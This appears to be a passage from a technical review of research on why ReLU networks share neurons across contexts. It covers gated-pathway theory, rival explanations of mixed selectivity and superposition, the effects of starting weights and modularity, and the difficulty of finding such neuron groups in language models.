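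The experimental result does not depend on the proof. Four pathways reproduced the ReLU network's loss, outputs and hidden-layer geometry, and matching all three by accident is much less likely than matching the loss curve alone. Grouping the network's neurons by their on-off patterns also recovered the same four gates. It is therefore reasonable to accept this description of the network, but not to treat it as proven to be the only one.

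It is less clear how far the description extends to other inputs. Every version of the context task uses the same kind of input, with a separate entry for each item and context. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) finds that the geometry of the inputs affects learning much more in ReLU networks than in networks with sigmoid-like neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, while the geometry of the targets affects it much less. Changing the structure of the outputs, as the 2025 paper does between its experiments, may therefore be a weaker test than changing the inputs.

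### More contexts

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with three, four and five contexts, this time giving every block of outputs the same hierarchical structure. In each case, the matching gated network had a common pathway and as many contextual pathways as contexts. Each contextual pathway was on in all contexts but one, so a contextual neuron served two contexts out of three, three out of four, or four out of five.

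The symmetry of these datasets makes an exact solution possible. With C contexts, the strength B of a mode in a contextual pathway follows

τ dB/dt = 2B[λ − BD/(C − 1)],

where D is the input variance on the examples for which the pathway is open. The divisor C − 1 summarizes the interaction with the other contextual pathways, which partly cancel its output. (For four and five contexts, the paper gives the overlap between two pathways' output directions as −1/6 and −1/12. The correct values are −1/3 and −1/4, and they lead to the final equations that the paper prints.) The resulting curves closely matched the simulations.

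The equation also casts doubt on the explanation based on learning speed. A pathway open in C − 1 contexts has input variance D = (C − 1)δ, where δ is the input variance of a pathway open in one context. Substituting δ for D/(C − 1) gives τ dB/dt = 2B(λ − δB), the same equation as for a one-context pathway, with the same λ. Once the common pathway has converged, sharing therefore doesn't speed up learning on these symmetric tasks, however many contexts there are.

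Any advantage must therefore arise earlier, while the common pathway is still learning. During that period, a pathway open in several contexts receives the shared properties from more examples, so it should grow faster and be larger when the second stage begins. In the original three-context task, the differences between the contexts could also contribute. The paper does not separate these possibilities. It also reports no competing gating scheme for four and five contexts, so it does not measure how the advantage changes with the number of contexts.

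### A second hidden layer

Adding a second hidden layer of ReLU neurons removes the restriction on checkerboard patterns, because neurons in the second layer can turn on or off depending on combinations of item and context computed in the first. The networks made little use of this ability. Every first-layer neuron was active on every example, so the layer was effectively linear and fully shared across contexts. The second layer again had a common pathway and contextual pathways that were each active in two of the three contexts.

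Training became less regular. Across 100 runs of each kind of network, the loss dropped at different times because the weights took different amounts of time to align with the singular vectors of the data. The theory assumes that this alignment happens early. Here the common pathway aligned after about 500 passes through the data, while the contextual pathways appeared only at about 12,000. Some runs never learned the best features exactly.

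The researchers compared the two kinds of network using the run closest to the average for each. The curves for these runs agreed closely, the spread across runs was similar, and the outputs matched wherever the loss levelled off. This is weaker evidence than the nearly exact match for one hidden layer, because the theory no longer predicts when an individual network will learn each part of the task.

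In their abstract, Jarvis and colleagues say that the preference for shared structure is "amplified" by more contexts and more hidden layers. For depth, the experiment supports this only in the sense that the network gains a layer that all contexts share. Neurons in the layer that separates the contexts still serve two of the three contexts, as they did without the extra layer. In their conference slides, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the more modest claim that networks "still prefer" mixed selectivity as contexts are added, and say that depth makes the dynamics inconsistent.

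## What shared neurons mean for interpreting trained networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its parts. They can start by describing each neuron by the inputs that activate it, but a neuron that is active in two out of three contexts is hard to describe simply. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the network has still learned a clean structure, and that this structure belongs to groups of neurons with the same on-off pattern.

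Even a whole group can be hard to label. In the earlier example, half of the items have a property in context 1 only. If a researcher switches off the pathway for contexts 2 and 3, the output for an item with the property stays at the correct value of 1 in context 1 but rises from 0 to 1/3 in contexts 2 and 3, so the pathway looks like a suppressor. But for a property that belongs to context 2, the same pathway adds 1/6 to the output in contexts 2 and 3, so it looks like a contributor. Neither label is right in general, because the output is the sum of four pathways and is correct only when all four are present.

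### Finding the groups

In the 2025 paper's main experiments, the researchers proposed the gates themselves and then checked them. An appendix describes a way to extract them from a ReLU network:

1. Train the network several times from different small random weights.
2. Every 100 passes through the data, record which examples activate each hidden neuron. In the three-context task, each neuron gets a row of 24 ones and zeros.
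3. Stack the rows from all recordings and all runs into one table.
4. Apply k-means, a standard method that sorts the rows into k clusters of similar rows. The average row of each cluster is a candidate gating pattern.
5. Build a gated network with these patterns and measure how far its outputs are from the ReLU network's. Repeat with other values of k, and stop where further clusters hardly reduce the error.

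Recording a network during training makes it easier to detect pathways such as the common pathway, which appears early. Combining several training runs also helps, because the order of the neurons and the number that share a function are arbitrary.

With two clusters, the method found the common pathway and one of the contextual pathways. With three, one cluster combined the always-on neurons with those for contexts 1 and 3, so its average in context 2 mixed neurons that were on with neurons that were off. If the two kinds were equally numerous, that average would be 0.5. Four clusters gave exactly the four pathways, and the error plot also supported using four.

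Jarvis and colleagues call the algorithm preliminary. They demonstrated it on a small task whose answer they already knew, and it works only if neurons keep the same pattern throughout training. The patterns also indicate only when a group of neurons is active. To find out what the group contributes, researchers still have to work out the modes that its pathway has learned.

### Rival explanations

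Learning speed is one of several proposed reasons for neurons to respond to more than one thing. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, while machine-learning researchers usually use the overlapping term polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the terms as synonyms, but defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features. The contextual neurons of the 2025 paper are certainly mixed-selective, but it is less clear whether they are polysemantic in this stricter sense, because the contexts concern the same items.

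The classic explanation for mixed selectivity in neuroscience, associated with Rigotti and colleagues' *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), is that neurons responding to combinations of item and context let a linear readout give context-dependent answers. With enough random combinations, the readout can learn almost any classification. The drawback, according to *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022), is that the code is relatively unstructured and not tailored to any task.

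In interpretability research, the best-known explanation for shared neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small models in 2022. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, with two features stored in a single number. One feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, so a ReLU readout can recover both as long as they are never active together. If they are active together with values of 1 and 0.4, the stored number is 0.6, and the readout gives 0.6 for the first feature and 0 for the second. When features are rare, they are seldom active together, and the saving in space is worth the occasional error.

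Features can share neurons without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not interfere because the directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions, not by the behaviour of single neurons.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) proposes another cause of shared neurons, which can operate alongside superposition. Random starting weights may make one neuron respond to two features, and training then strengthens the overlap, even when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

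Energy use may also affect whether neurons are shared. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) analyze networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and which must keep activity and weights low. Suppose a network encodes two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1. A neuron for one variable needs a constant offset of 1 to avoid going negative, and energy use grows with the square of the offset, so two separate neurons use 1 + 1 = 2 units. If both variables can be −1 at once, a shared neuron needs an offset of 2 and uses 4 units. If that combination never occurs and the lowest sum is −1, the shared neuron needs an offset of only 1 and uses 1 unit. In one of their tests, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones.

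These explanations differ in what they predict for a network with neurons to spare.

| Explanation | Why neurons mix | Prediction when neurons are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Combinations make more tasks solvable | Many different response patterns |
| Superposition | Features outnumber dimensions | Little need to share |
| Accident | Starting weights overlap by chance | Few overlaps, different in each run |
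| Energy | Sharing can reduce total activity | Depends on the data and the penalties |
| Learning speed | Shared neurons can learn from more examples | Sharing persists, in the same groups each time |

The main network in the 2025 paper had 700 hidden neurons for 24 examples. That was enough for each example to have its own neuron, with 676 left over, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Chance does not explain it either. If each example were assigned to one of the 700 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be about 0.4, and the pairs would change from run to run. Random mixing would also produce many more than four patterns. Training minimized only the squared error, so the network did not share neurons to reduce an energy penalty.

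That leaves learning speed as the best explanation, although the equations for the symmetric tasks showed that any speed advantage must arise before the common pathway has converged. None of this counts against superposition in language models, which may well have many more features than neurons.

### The influence of the starting weights

Jarvis and Saxe have themselves shown, with other co-authors, that a network's starting weights can change how much its neurons share. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analyzed a linear network in which two hidden neurons compete to learn one output. For each neuron, let h be the outgoing weight and w the incoming weights. The imbalance

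λ = h² − wwᵀ

stays constant throughout training, and the speed of learning depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²d²),

where s is the singular value of the task and d the input variance. (Here λ is the imbalance, not a singular value as in earlier sections.) With s = d = 1, a balanced neuron has k = 2, while a neuron with λ = 2 has k = 2.8. If one neuron is sufficiently more imbalanced than the other, it finishes learning before the other has properly started. It then carries the whole mapping alone.

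Earlier work had suggested that the choice of nonlinearity determines whether neurons specialize, with sigmoid-like neurons specializing and ReLU neurons not. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues reversed both results by choosing different initial weights. They also trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. As they increased the scale of the initial weights, the numbers corresponded less cleanly to separate factors of variation, but the reconstruction error hardly changed. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

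The 2025 paper on ReLU networks presents its sharing result as agreeing with earlier findings that networks have no built-in preference for disentangled representations, in which each part encodes one factor. The autoencoder experiment suggests that suitable starting weights can create this preference. This doesn't contradict the sharing result, because "specialization" in the two-neuron analysis means that one neuron accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive, and that neuron could still be active in two contexts. But the sharing experiments used tiny starting weights and their theory assumes balanced layers, so the same four groups may not appear when the layers start out imbalanced.

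Specialization also helped elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects the weights most important to an old task while a network learns a new one.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

The 2023 theory implies that a module specializes fully only if it receives none of the competing information. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) examined what happens when it receives a little. They built a network of two recurrent modules, each with 25 neurons, and gave each module its own image of a handwritten digit. The digit the network had to report depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or one of each. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and send the other module one bit.

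The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A standard measure of how separate the wiring is,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. Even above Q = 0.4, which means fewer than one in nine of the possible connections, the modules specialized only weakly. The researchers measured specialization by reading the digit from each module's activity, by disabling a module, and by correlating activity with the digits. All three measures rose sharply only near the maximum of Q.

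Modules specialized more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them, and less when the two digits were often the same. The effect of correlated digits resembles the 2023 car example, in which a module learns whatever happens to accompany its target. The effect of module size is compatible with superposition, where a shortage of neurons makes features share them, because specialization here describes whole modules and superposition describes individual neurons. A small module cannot handle both digits, so the neighbouring module handles one of them, but the neurons inside the small module may still be thoroughly mixed.

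Specialization also changed during a computation, so a label that fits a module at one step may be wrong at the next. When many connections linked the modules, specialization dropped as soon as they began to communicate.

### Networks that do form single-context neurons

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) seems to report the opposite of the 2025 result. Johnston and Fusi trained networks with 200 hidden ReLU neurons, usually in two contexts. Each stimulus had three binary features that mattered and four that did not, and each context had its own randomly chosen rules for sorting stimuli into two categories. When the input represented each feature separately, some hidden neurons became active in only one context. These single-context neurons disappeared when every combination of features had its own input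 direction, regardless of the number of rules per context.

Johnston and Fusi also attribute their result to learning speed. They split the input into a separate-feature part and a combination part, and trained a network on each alone. In networks trained on the full input, single-context neurons began to disappear at the point where the combination part became faster to learn from.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the number of contexts. With three, four and five contexts, the contextual neurons in the 2025 paper were active in all contexts but one. If the same pattern holds with two contexts, each of these neurons is active in only one, so the sharing theory also predicts single-context neurons. The measure of specialization also contributes to the apparent conflict. Johnston and Fusi count a neuron as specialized only if it is nearly silent in every context except one, so they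 would not count a neuron active in two contexts out of three, even though it clearly distinguishes the third.

The tasks differ in other ways too:

| | Jarvis and colleagues | Johnston and Fusi |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 3 to 5 | Usually 2 |
| Input | One entry per item and per context | From separate features to full combinations |
| Outputs | Some properties apply in every context | Independent random rules in each context |
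| Starting weights | Very small | Ordinary size |

The outputs probably matter most. A pathway gains from being open in another context only if the examples there strengthen the correlation it learns from. Properties that apply in every context do this, but independent random rules on average do not. The inputs are harder to compare. In the three-context task, the 24 examples span 10 independent directions. In Johnston and Fusi's usual setting, 256 distinct stimuli span 8 directions when the features are separate and 256 when every combination of features has its own direction. The 2025 input lies in between, and as with their separate-feature input, the network must combine item and context itself.

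An experiment with three or more contexts, whose rules overlap by a controlled amount, would test the sharing theory much better than one with two contexts. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, a later version of their paper, Johnston and Fusi apply their conclusion to complex behaviour in general, with context-dependent tasks as one example.

When their networks had combination inputs and enough rules, no clear group of single-context neurons formed, but the activity in each context still occupied its own subspace, meaning its own set of directions in the space of all the neurons' activities. A neuron-by-neuron search, such as clustering neurons by their on-off states, could miss this structure. Something similar may occur in brains. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) found that mice performing a memory task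 reused specialized subspaces of neural activity for new stimuli and for different types of memory.

### Looking for groups in language models

Many methods for interpreting language models already analyze more than single neurons. Sparse autoencoders, for example, describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights into components, so it is the closest counterpart to the pathways of the 2025 paper. But finding such components does not test the theory of shared gating, because they don't have to correspond to groups of neurons that switch on and off together.

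Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a small network with 50 hidden neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network computed the function for half of the features and dropped the rest. When the training penalized the fourth power of the error instead, the network computed it for all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Transferring one feature's activity pattern to another feature's neurons switched the output to the second feature in every pair tested. Features shared neurons in this experiment because there were too few neurons and because the training heavily penalized dropping a feature, which is quite different from the 2025 setting.

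In language models, even counting mixed neurons is difficult. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear to respond to several concepts when it is responding to one word with several meanings. Scores for recovered features can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders with directions that had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

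To test the 2025 theory directly in a language model, researchers would have to find a small set of on-off patterns, build a gated network from them, and show that it learns in the same way as the original. Jarvis and colleagues could record every neuron's state on every possible input because there were only 24 inputs. In a language model, researchers could record only a sample of inputs, and neurons that always switched together in that sample might not do so on other text.
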